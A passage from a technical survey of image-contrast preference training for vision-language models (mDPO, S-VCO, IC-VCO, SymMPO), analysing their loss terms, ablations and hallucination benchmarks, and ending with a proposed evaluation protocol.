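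For image pairs, whoever builds the dataset decides that the true image wins, so the loss may not need a theory of human preference at all. Suppose someone shows a model one of two images, chosen by a coin toss, and it writes the answer $y$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it saw $m_w$ is

$$\frac{\pi(y\mid m_w,q)}{\pi(y\mid m_w,q)+\pi(y\mid m_l,q)}=\sigma\big(\log\pi(y\mid m_w,q)-\log\pi(y\mid m_l,q)\big).$$

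This is the image-contrast formula with $\beta=1$ and no reference model. On this reading, the loss trains the model so that its probabilities can be used to identify which image an answer belongs to, and no partition function appears. The reference model and a smaller $\beta$ are then practical additions that experiments have to justify.

Researchers continue to use the two-image comparison. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) still presents it as the way to extend DPO to visual preferences.

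### IC-VCO: both images in one prompt

IC-VCO avoids the leftover because both sides of every comparison have the same input, a prompt $M$ that contains both photos in random order. The method needs a model that accepts several images. As before, $y_1$ is the correct answer for the original photo $m_1$, and $y_2$ is the correct answer for the altered photo $m_2$. Let $q_1$ be the question with an added instruction to answer from $m_1$, such as "respond based on the first image". Both answers then depend on $(M,q_1)$, so $Z(M,q_1)$ cancels as in DPO. Let $p_M$ and $p_1$ be the probabilities that the model prefers the right answer with two photos and with one:

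$$p_M=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(M,q_1,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(M,q_1,y_2)\big),\qquad p_1=\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_1,q,y_1)-\hat r_\theta(m_1,q,y_2)\big).$$

The term that links the two is a form of distillation, with $p_M$ as a fixed target for $p_1$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}=-\big[p_M\log p_1+(1-p_M)\log(1-p_1)\big].$$

The term applies only if $p_M>0.5$ and $p_1<p_M$, so that the two-photo comparison never teaches a wrong preference or makes the single-photo one less confident. The loss for one photo is

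$$\mathcal L=\tfrac12\Big[0.75\,(-\log p_M+A_M)+1.75\,(-\log p_1+A_1)+0.3\,\mathcal L_{\text{distill}}\Big],$$

where $A_M$ and $A_1$ are anchor terms at 0 for the preferred answer in each setting. The total adds the same expression with the photos swapped. On edited data, $p_1$ uses only the tokens that the edit changed, while $p_M$ uses the full answers. Before preference training, the model gets a round of supervised training that includes two-photo prompts, so that it learns to follow the instruction.

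The distillation term can't have much influence at these weights. Its push on the single-photo margin is $0.3\,(p_M-p_1)$, compared with $1.75\,(1-p_1)$ from the ordinary comparison, and both push the same way. If $p_M=0.9$ and $p_1=0.6$, the pushes are 0.09 and 0.70. Since $p_M$ is at most 1, distillation adds at most about 17% to the push from the ordinary comparison. In effect, it gives slightly more weight to pairs that the model can already distinguish when given both photos.

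The ablation used LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B and edited photos. The average covers five tests, including BLINK, a collection of 14 visual perception tasks.

| Version | Average | HallusionBench, all questions | AMBER, relations | BLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full IC-VCO | 63.35 | 63.51 | 70.47 | 49.44 |
| No single-photo part | 62.69 | 61.72 | 70.19 | 48.76 |
| No distillation | 63.04 | 62.68 | 69.93 | 49.77 |
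| Distillation without its two conditions | 63.22 | 62.35 | 70.71 | 50.34 |
| Distillation that also adjusts $p_M$ | 63.12 | 62.67 | 70.29 | 49.65 |
| All tokens in $p_1$ | 63.10 | 61.72 | 72.58 | 50.18 |
| No anchors | 61.15 | 63.09 | 73.56 | 46.61 |

Removing the anchors lowered the average but improved the AMBER relation score. Preference training on two-photo prompts alone kept most of the gain, though the tests mostly use one image at a time. The changes to distillation lowered scores by about 0.3 points or less, as expected from distillation's small weight.

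The table doesn't include a version of IC-VCO without its distinguishing two-photo part. SymMPO is close to that version because, in this study, it made the same single-photo comparisons in both directions, with anchors. It averaged 62.11, 1.24 points below IC-VCO, though it also had a margin-consistency term and different weights. BLINK accounts for 0.85 of those 1.24 points. Many BLINK questions include several images, so part of IC-VCO's advantage may come from practice with such prompts.

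Putting two photos in one prompt also makes accuracy depend on their order. Late in training, the two-photo comparison was right 8.4 points more often when the target photo came second, while the difference in the single-photo comparison was only 0.6 points. Random ordering averages out this effect.

### Experiments on the mismatch

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* also tests whether the leftover $c$ hurts performance. Since $c$ is hard to estimate, the study compares a model trained only on response pairs with one trained only on image pairs. The model trained on image pairs scored 1.97 points lower on generated photos and 0.56 points lower on edited ones.

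Image pairs, unlike response pairs, don't directly train the choice between two answers to the same photo, so the gap can't be attributed to the partition function. Neither loss has an anchor as written, and image pairs probably need one more than response pairs do.

If $c$ shrinks when the two images are equally easy to answer about, the gap should be smaller on edited photos, as it is. The style shortcut would also explain this result, because generated photos make the shortcut easier and only the image-contrast loss rewards it.

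A second experiment reintroduced a mismatch within IC-VCO's two-photo prompts by changing only the instruction, so that $y_1$ had to score higher when the prompt asked about $m_1$ than when it asked about $m_2$. This also lowered the scores, but less than swapping the images did. The paper suggests that changing the instruction disturbs the input less than changing an image does, and that seeing both photos gives stronger supervision.

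This control may weaken the objection more than support it. Both prompts contain the same photos, and each asks an answerable question about one of them, so their partition functions should be similar and $c$ should be small. If scores fall anyway, the more likely cause is that the model is no longer trained to choose between answers. That could then also explain much of the gap in the single-photo experiment.

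Methods that keep the mismatch also did well in the same study. mDPO beat DPO with both models and both kinds of data, by 0.16 to 1.62 points. Its anchor may explain that lead, since removing the anchors lowered IC-VCO's score by 2.2 points. S-VCO's lead is harder to explain this way. It beat DPO in all four settings, by 0.26 to 1.03 points, but in its original form it has no anchor or response pairs, and all its terms compare rewards across different inputs.

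Luo and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Image-DPO, which trains only on image pairs, beat their Text-DPO control on ViLP, so image pairs need not do worse than response pairs just because the partition function doesn't cancel. The result doesn't show that image pairs are better in general, because the control's response pairs came from the model itself and may have been poor.

In the SymMPO paper, all three losses used the same 21,400 training examples. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on AMBER's yes-or-no questions was 71.3% with DPO, 80.6% with mDPO and 82.6% with SymMPO. mDPO therefore achieved most of the improvement over DPO despite the mismatch. SymMPO's further 2 points may come from the second correct answer as easily as from the cancelled term.

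A cleaner test would keep the image pairs and change only the offset, for example by adding 2 inside the sigmoid for a random half of the pairs and subtracting 2 for the rest. If that barely changed the scores, the leftover could hardly explain a gap of 1.97 points. Estimating the real $c$ would take more work, because it would require sampling many answers from the reference model for each image, scoring them with a separate reward model and averaging $e^{r/\beta}$. At $\beta=0.1$, a few of the highest-scoring answers would dominate that average, so the estimate would be noisy.

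## Measuring whether the trained model uses the image more

Most papers on image pairs judge a method by the trained model's hallucination rate. A lower rate is valuable in itself, but a model can achieve it by describing less. To measure directly whether the answers depend on the image, a test must remove or change the image.

A model can produce fewer descriptions with errors by mentioning fewer objects, without recognizing them any better. If it mentions ten objects per description, each with an independent 10% chance of being wrong, about 65% of its descriptions contain an error. With five objects, that figure drops to 41%. The share of wrong mentions stays at 10% here, but it can also fall if the model leaves out the objects it is least confident about.

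*Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) warns that overly cautious captions can get a low CHAIR score. *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024) recommends reporting recall, the share of objects in the picture that the model mentions, alongside hallucination scores. It also found CHAIR and Object HalBench to be very noisy.

In a comparison by Feng and colleagues, Gemini-2.5-Pro made at least one error in 75.1% of its AMBER descriptions, while LLaVA-1.5-7B, before preference training, did so in only 36.4%. The share of object mentions that were wrong was much closer, at 9.5% for Gemini and 7.8% for LLaVA, but Gemini covered 78.0% of the annotated objects and LLaVA only 51.0%. Ranking the models only by how many descriptions contain an error would put LLaVA, a small model from 2023, far ahead of Gemini, a much stronger one.

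### Two direct tests

Wu and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

$$\mathrm{PPL}_\theta(y\mid m,q)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)\Big).$$

This test led to S-VCO. Captions had the lowest perplexity with no image, higher perplexity with a contradicting image, and the highest with the matching image.

Part of this pattern may come from style. A model tuned for conversation might assign a bare caption low probability as a reply to any photo. Comparing the two images is more informative because the style of the caption is the same for both. The difference in log perplexity between them is $G_\theta/|y|$, the gap per token that the image-contrast term enlarges. This comparison is still imperfect, since most of the contradicting images were synthetic and could differ from photos in other ways.

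The second test asks whether training helps most on benchmarks that require the image. Wu and colleagues defined a benchmark's visual dependence as the percentage by which the untrained model's score drops when the images are removed. The score drops only about 4% on ScienceQA and drops most on LLaVA-Bench, MM-Vet and MMHalBench. They plotted each method's improvement against this dependence. Improvement rose most steeply with dependence for S-VCO and also rose for DPO and mDPO, while supervised training did worse on the more dependent benchmarks.

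However, visual dependence also reflects the answer format. A model that gets 70% right on questions with two options can still get 50% by guessing, so it can lose at most 29% of its score. Open-ended benchmarks have no such floor. The three benchmarks with the highest visual dependence all use GPT-4 to grade written answers, so a model that has learned a style that GPT-4 rates highly would show the same upward trend. For LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, these three benchmarks account for more than four fifths of S-VCO's average improvement.

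### Which methods have direct evidence

The perplexity test covered only the model before preference training. The visual-dependence plot covers trained models, but it compares benchmark scores without swapping the image paired with any question.

Feng and colleagues report in an appendix how the gap between the two images changes with training. PEA-DPO's loss directly enlarges that gap, so an increase is the least one would expect. An increase would be stronger evidence if the test images were altered differently from the training images.

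Fu and colleagues instead compared LLaVA's internal representations of 150 photos, correct descriptions of them, and descriptions with invented content. They gave the model each photo and description as a separate input and projected the resulting vectors onto a plane. Photos and correct descriptions lay closer together after training with the image term than after DPO. This is only indirect evidence, because a model can represent a photo and its description similarly and still answer without using the photo.

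*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) tests its trained model on degraded images and on how faithfully it perceives the regions it attends to. Robustness to degraded images is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model relies more on the image, because a model that never used the image would be perfectly robust.

The most direct evidence comes from two experiments covered earlier: the slide swaps in the pathology study and Chen and Li's comparison of answer probabilities with and without the image. For mDPO on ordinary photos, the published evidence is mainly benchmark scores.

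### mDPO against DPO

Wang and colleagues trained both methods on the same 10,000 preference pairs with the same settings.

| | Bunny-3B, before | DPO | mDPO | LLaVA-1.5-7B, before | DPO | mDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench grade | 2.11 | 2.28 | 2.96 | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.39 |
| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 58% | 56% | 42% | 57% | 65% | 54% |
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | 43.0% | 44.3% | 27.0% | 54.7% | 49.0% | 35.7% |
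| AMBER hallucination rate | 64.9% | 58.9% | 37.7% | 34.7% | 34.5% | 24.5% |
| AMBER object coverage | 75.6% | 74.1% | 67.4% | 51.8% | 55.1% | 52.4% |

mDPO has a lower hallucination rate than DPO in every comparison. To judge how much of this could be chance, take Bunny's MMHalBench rates of 0.42 and 0.56. With 96 questions, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.42\times0.58}{96}+\frac{0.56\times0.44}{96}}\approx0.071.$$

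The difference of 0.14 is about two standard errors, which is borderline evidence. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would probably give a smaller standard error. The evidence from Object HalBench and AMBER is stronger, since the two methods differ by more than three standard errors on both tests for each model.

The next table shows how large a true difference must be for a test to detect it 80% of the time at the 5% significance level. The calculation treats the two models' results as independent.

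| Test | Size | Typical hallucination rate | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench | 96 questions | 50% | 20 points |
| Object HalBench | 300 descriptions | 20% | 9 points |
| AMBER, descriptions | 1,004 descriptions | 30% | 6 points |

Many of the differences reported in this field are smaller than that. These figures also include only the variation from the choice of test questions, not the variation between training runs.

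About half of Bunny's gain on MMHalBench from using mDPO instead of DPO comes from questions with a false premise, such as asking for the color of an object that isn't in the picture. DPO scored 1.50 on these questions and mDPO scored 4.17. There are 12 questions of each type, according to *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026). If individual grades have a standard deviation of about 2, the difference is a little over three standard errors, so it is probably real even though it is the largest among the eight question types. On the other 84 questions, mDPO's average lead is about 0.4.

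A model could score well on questions with false premises either by using the image or by rejecting every premise. Asking the same questions about photos for which the premise is true would distinguish these explanations.

Wang and colleagues also asked experts to compare the two Bunny models' answers on MMHalBench. The experts rated mDPO's answer at least as good as DPO's on 89% of the questions. This makes it less likely that mDPO's higher grades come only from bias in the automatic grader.

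### Correct objects lost with the invented ones

Wang and colleagues call mDPO's loss of coverage minor compared with its reduction in hallucination. AMBER's scores allow a rough check of this claim. If a model covers a share $C$ of the annotated objects, and a share $h$ of its mentions are wrong, it makes about $C\,h/(1-h)$ wrong mentions per annotated object. This estimate treats averages over descriptions as totals. The table compares DPO with two methods that add image pairs, using results from Wang and colleagues for mDPO and from Fu and colleagues for CHiP.

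| Model and method | Correct objects per 100 annotated, DPO | With image pairs | Invented objects per 100 annotated, DPO | With image pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bunny-3B, mDPO | 74.1 | 67.4 | 6.4 | 3.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, mDPO | 55.1 | 52.4 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHiP | 61.0 | 57.8 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| Muffin-13B, CHiP | 46.9 | 45.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

In each case, for every invented object the model stopped mentioning, it also left out roughly two correct ones. That may suit a medical report better than a description for a blind reader.

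The models did not leave out objects at random, which for Bunny would have removed about twelve correct objects for every invented one. But the untrained model may already have had lower confidence in the objects it invented. Training could then have made it mention only high-confidence objects, without changing how it processes the image.

To test this, one could remove the least probable objects from the DPO model's descriptions until coverage equals mDPO's, then count the remaining errors. If mDPO still made fewer errors, caution alone could not explain its lead. Feng and colleagues made the closest comparison. On Object HalBench, PEA-DPO and another preference method, DAMA, had similar recall (52.3% and 54.5%), but 4.3% of PEA-DPO's descriptions mentioned absent objects, compared with 10.3% of DAMA's. Brevity alone therefore does not explain PEA-DPO's advantage, but the two methods differ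 in too many ways to attribute it to the image pairs.

### Why scores from different papers don't compare

The same untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B gets different scores in different papers. Wang and colleagues report that Object HalBench counts 15.9% of the model's object mentions as wrong, while Feng and colleagues report 25.2% and *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* reports 27.9%. If two trained models differed by this much, the better score would look like a major advance.

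Training data matters even more. After DPO, 49.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mentioned absent objects in the mDPO paper, compared with 12.9% in the SymMPO paper. Both papers used the same DPO loss but different preference pairs and training settings. Within each paper, switching from DPO to mDPO changed the rate by much less, raising it in one and lowering it in the other. A new method that comes with new data should therefore be compared with DPO trained on that data.

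### Contrastive data against ordinary data

Wu and colleagues trained models with DPO and mDPO on either ordinary preference pairs from VLFeedback or contrasting image pairs from MVC. The table gives the average relative improvement on nine scores over the model before this training.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B, VLFeedback | LLaVA-1.5-7B, MVC | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, VLFeedback | LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave-7B, MVC |
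|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +0.82% | +7.54% | −0.11% | +4.70% |
| mDPO | +2.34% | +1.43% | +1.88% | +4.67% |
| S-VCO | – | +12.17% | – | +8.59% |

On VLFeedback, replacing DPO with mDPO adds 1.5 to 2 points, while keeping DPO and replacing the data with MVC adds 4.8 to 6.7 points. For LLaVA-1.5, DPO on contrastive data (+7.54%) beats mDPO on ordinary data (+2.34%), although DPO has no image-contrast term. A good part of the gain credited to training on image pairs may therefore come from better questions and answers.

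The comparison is imperfect because the learning rate was ten times lower on MVC than on VLFeedback, and lower still for mDPO on LLaVA-1.5. S-VCO's lead of 4 to 5 points over DPO on the same MVC data is better evidence that the loss matters. But for LLaVA-1.5 that lead does not extend to MMVP, the test of visual detail, where S-VCO scored 56.0, the same as the untrained model.

### DPO and mDPO on the SymMPO data

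The SymMPO paper trained DPO, mDPO and SymMPO on identical data at two model sizes.

| | 7B, DPO | mDPO | SymMPO | 13B, DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, descriptions with an absent object | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% | 15.4% | 20.9% | 20.4% |
| MMHalBench grade | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 | 2.65 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| MMHalBench hallucination rate | 49.0% | 50.0% | 42.7% | 45.8% | 43.8% | 39.6% |
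| AMBER, yes-or-no accuracy | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% | 69.2% | 83.8% | 84.9% |
| AMBER, F1 | 82.6% | 86.3% | 87.7% | 84.6% | 88.8% | 89.1% |

mDPO does much better than DPO on AMBER's yes-or-no questions but worse on Object HalBench. At 7B the difference on Object HalBench is 2.3 standard errors, and at 13B it has the same sign. The caption errors that the paper blames can't be the whole explanation, because DPO trained on the same preferred answers. The anchor may add to the problem by making mDPO and SymMPO raise the probability of those answers more strongly, including any errors in them. The table doesn't include object coverage, so DPO may also have scored well by describing less.

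DPO's AMBER scores look odd. F1 combines precision and recall for one of the two answers, yes or no. If accuracy and F1 were computed on the same responses, an accuracy of $a$ would allow an F1 of at most $2a/(1+a)$. For the 13B DPO model that limit is 81.8%, but the reported F1 is 84.6%. At 7B the reported F1 is just below its limit, which would mean that almost all the correct responses gave the same answer.

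mDPO leads by 9 to 15 points in accuracy but only about 4 points in F1, possibly because the DPO models often replied with something other than yes or no and the two scores treated those replies differently. If so, part of the accuracy lead comes from following the answer format. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* reports the number of unparsed answers as a separate AMBER score, and the same count here would show whether this happened.

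### Six methods on the same photos

*Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* has the broadest comparison, with six methods, two models and two sources of contrasting photos. All methods started with the same round of supervised fine-tuning, and all used greedy decoding, which avoids sampling randomness by always picking the most probable token.

On LLaVA-OneVision with edited photos, DPO raised the average score from 62.46 before any of this training to 66.08. Some of that 3.62-point gain may come from the supervised round, for which the paper reports no separate score. mDPO, V-DPO, S-VCO and SymMPO averaged at most 0.26 points more than DPO, and IC-VCO averaged 0.74 more.

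A spread of 0.26 points is too small to rank the five methods. HallusionBench, one of the five tests in the average, has 1,129 questions, so an accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. An error of that size in one test shifts the average by about 0.3 points. The methods differ more on LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave, where mDPO beats DPO by 1.3 points with generated photos and 1.6 with edited ones.

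The individual AMBER scores show a clearer pattern than the averages. The table covers models trained on edited photos. mDPO, SymMPO and IC-VCO include an anchor term, while the original versions of DPO, V-DPO and S-VCO do not.

| Method | Anchor | NeXT-Interleave, existence | NeXT-Interleave, relations | OneVision, existence | OneVision, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 89.03 | 74.51 | 91.67 | 75.98 |
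| DPO | no | 92.47 | 76.20 | 94.24 | 80.99 |
| V-DPO | no | 91.98 | 76.50 | 94.65 | 81.56 |
| S-VCO | no | 91.41 | 79.15 | 95.36 | 79.10 |
| mDPO | yes | 92.55 | 74.64 | 96.28 | 76.39 |
| SymMPO | yes | 92.89 | 74.52 | 96.24 | 76.03 |
| IC-VCO | yes | 92.73 | 70.47 | 97.12 | 73.96 |

Every method with an anchor scores higher on object existence, and lower on relations between objects, than every method without one. Both models trained on generated photos show the same split. S-VCO compares images in all of its terms, yet its pattern of scores is closer to DPO's than to mDPO's. Removing the anchors from IC-VCO lowered its existence score by 1.8 points and raised its relation score by 3.1.

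The anchor thus seems to account for much of the difference between mDPO's and DPO's AMBER scores, though papers usually attribute that difference to the image pairs. A change in how readily the model answers "yes" could produce such a trade-off, and measuring accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" answers would show whether it did.

Training against altered images could make a model worse at answering questions about corrupted photos, which R-Bench tests. LLaVA-OneVision scored 66.2 and 72.0 on the benchmark's two parts before training. After training with any of the five earlier methods, it scored 63.0 to 64.7 on the first part and 68.4 to 70.5 on the second. DPO, which has no image-contrast term, caused about the same decline as the others, so that term is probably not the cause. LLaVA-NeXT-Interleave improved on both parts with every method.

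### Newer and larger models

These comparisons use open models, mostly with 3 to 13 billion parameters, and many use LLaVA-1.5, which dates from 2023. Newer models still have the problem. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced an object in the picture with a different one and then asked models about the original object, so "yes" was always wrong. LLaVA-1.5-7B said yes 63% of the time, Gemma-3-12B 50% and InternVL3-8B 37%. The rates for Qwen3-VL were 27% with 4 billion parameters, 34% with 8 billion and 35% with 32 billion, so larger models in that family did no better.

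Replacing the object often changed how strongly a model favored its answer without changing the answer itself. A test that records only right and wrong answers can therefore miss some of the image's influence.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) studied eleven open models in *Believing Is Seeing*, using images that contradict a model's expectations. Damaging the contradictory object could change whether a model answered according to the image, while damaging an equal area elsewhere did not. They identified attention heads through which the image influences the choice, but amplifying these heads recovered only 12% to 33% of the cases in which expectation had overridden the image.

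There are fewer results on training newer models. Earlier sections covered two with Qwen2.5-VL. Training on pairs of edited charts clearly helped the 7B model, but penalizing text-only gains helped the 3B model little. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B by comparing answers under real and counterfactual images. It also sorts test questions into three groups by how much they depend on the image. DPO scored 88.5, 84.1 and 78.2 in these groups, while DA-DPO, a variant that reweights the training pairs, scored 89.0, 86.5 and 82.4. If the groups run from least to most dependent, as the falling scores suggest, an overall average would hide most of the difference between the two methods. Grouping questions this way is better than comparing whole benchmarks because the answer format can stay the same across groups.

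*VC-OPD* (2026) uses altered images in distillation, where a 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL learns from a 7B version. The 3B model's average score was 46.64 without altered images, 48.29 when the altered images were missing random patches, and 44.36 when they were replaced with unrelated images. The lower score with unrelated images agrees with the finding that a random other photo makes a poor rejected image in preference training. These results don't show that preference training on image pairs would bring a similar gain.

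### A minimal evaluation protocol

A group with one trained model and a few thousand test questions can avoid most of these problems with the following steps.

1. **Train a matched DPO baseline.** Use the same response pairs, starting model, number of steps and effort in tuning the learning rate. If the method uses a second correct answer for the altered image, let DPO train on that answer too. Add a run with DPO and the anchor, since the anchor alone may explain part of the result.

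2. **Run an image-swap test.** Collect pairs of images for which the same question has different answers, $y_1$ for $m_1$ and $y_2$ for $m_2$. They should not come from the process that made the training images, and NaturalBench's pairs of real photos are a good source. For each pair, compute

$$S_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid m_1,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid m_1,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid m_2,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid m_2,q)}.$$

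In $S_\theta$, a preference for one answer's wording cancels out, and so does a tendency to make every answer less probable under edited images. The test needs four forward passes per pair and no generated text. Training can also raise $S_\theta$ by making the model more confident in general, so evaluations should also report how often the model prefers the right answer under both images.

3. **Include images that should not change the answer.** Alter an irrelevant area of the same size, as Vankadaru and DuTell did, and check that the preference between the answers stays nearly the same. If the test swaps images inside the model, also replace an image with itself. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (2026) did both. It also compared its test code, with no swap, against ordinary generation. In one condition, the two produced identical text in only 68 of 96 cases, although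 the final answers agreed in 93. The unswapped baseline should therefore run through the same code as the swap.

4. **Report coverage and length.** Next to each hallucination rate, give the share of wrong mentions, object coverage, the average number of words and how often the model repeats itself. If coverage fell, compare the methods again at equal coverage. For yes-or-no tests, add the share of "yes" answers and the share of replies that are neither.

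5. **Score all models with the same grader.** This includes the untrained model, because its published scores may come from a different version of the grader or the test. For MMHalBench, also count failed gradings. In the scoring that *ReWEIGH the Evidence* describes, a grader reply without a valid rating becomes a 0 and therefore counts as a hallucination.

6. **Repeat the training with several seeds.** The main comparison tables discussed here give one score per method, with no spread over training runs. Three runs per method are a reasonable minimum for large effects. If runs differed by a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two averages of three would have a standard error of about 0.4. It would then take about 30 runs per method to establish a difference of 0.26 points. Choose the checkpoint on separate validation data, and compare the models question by question.
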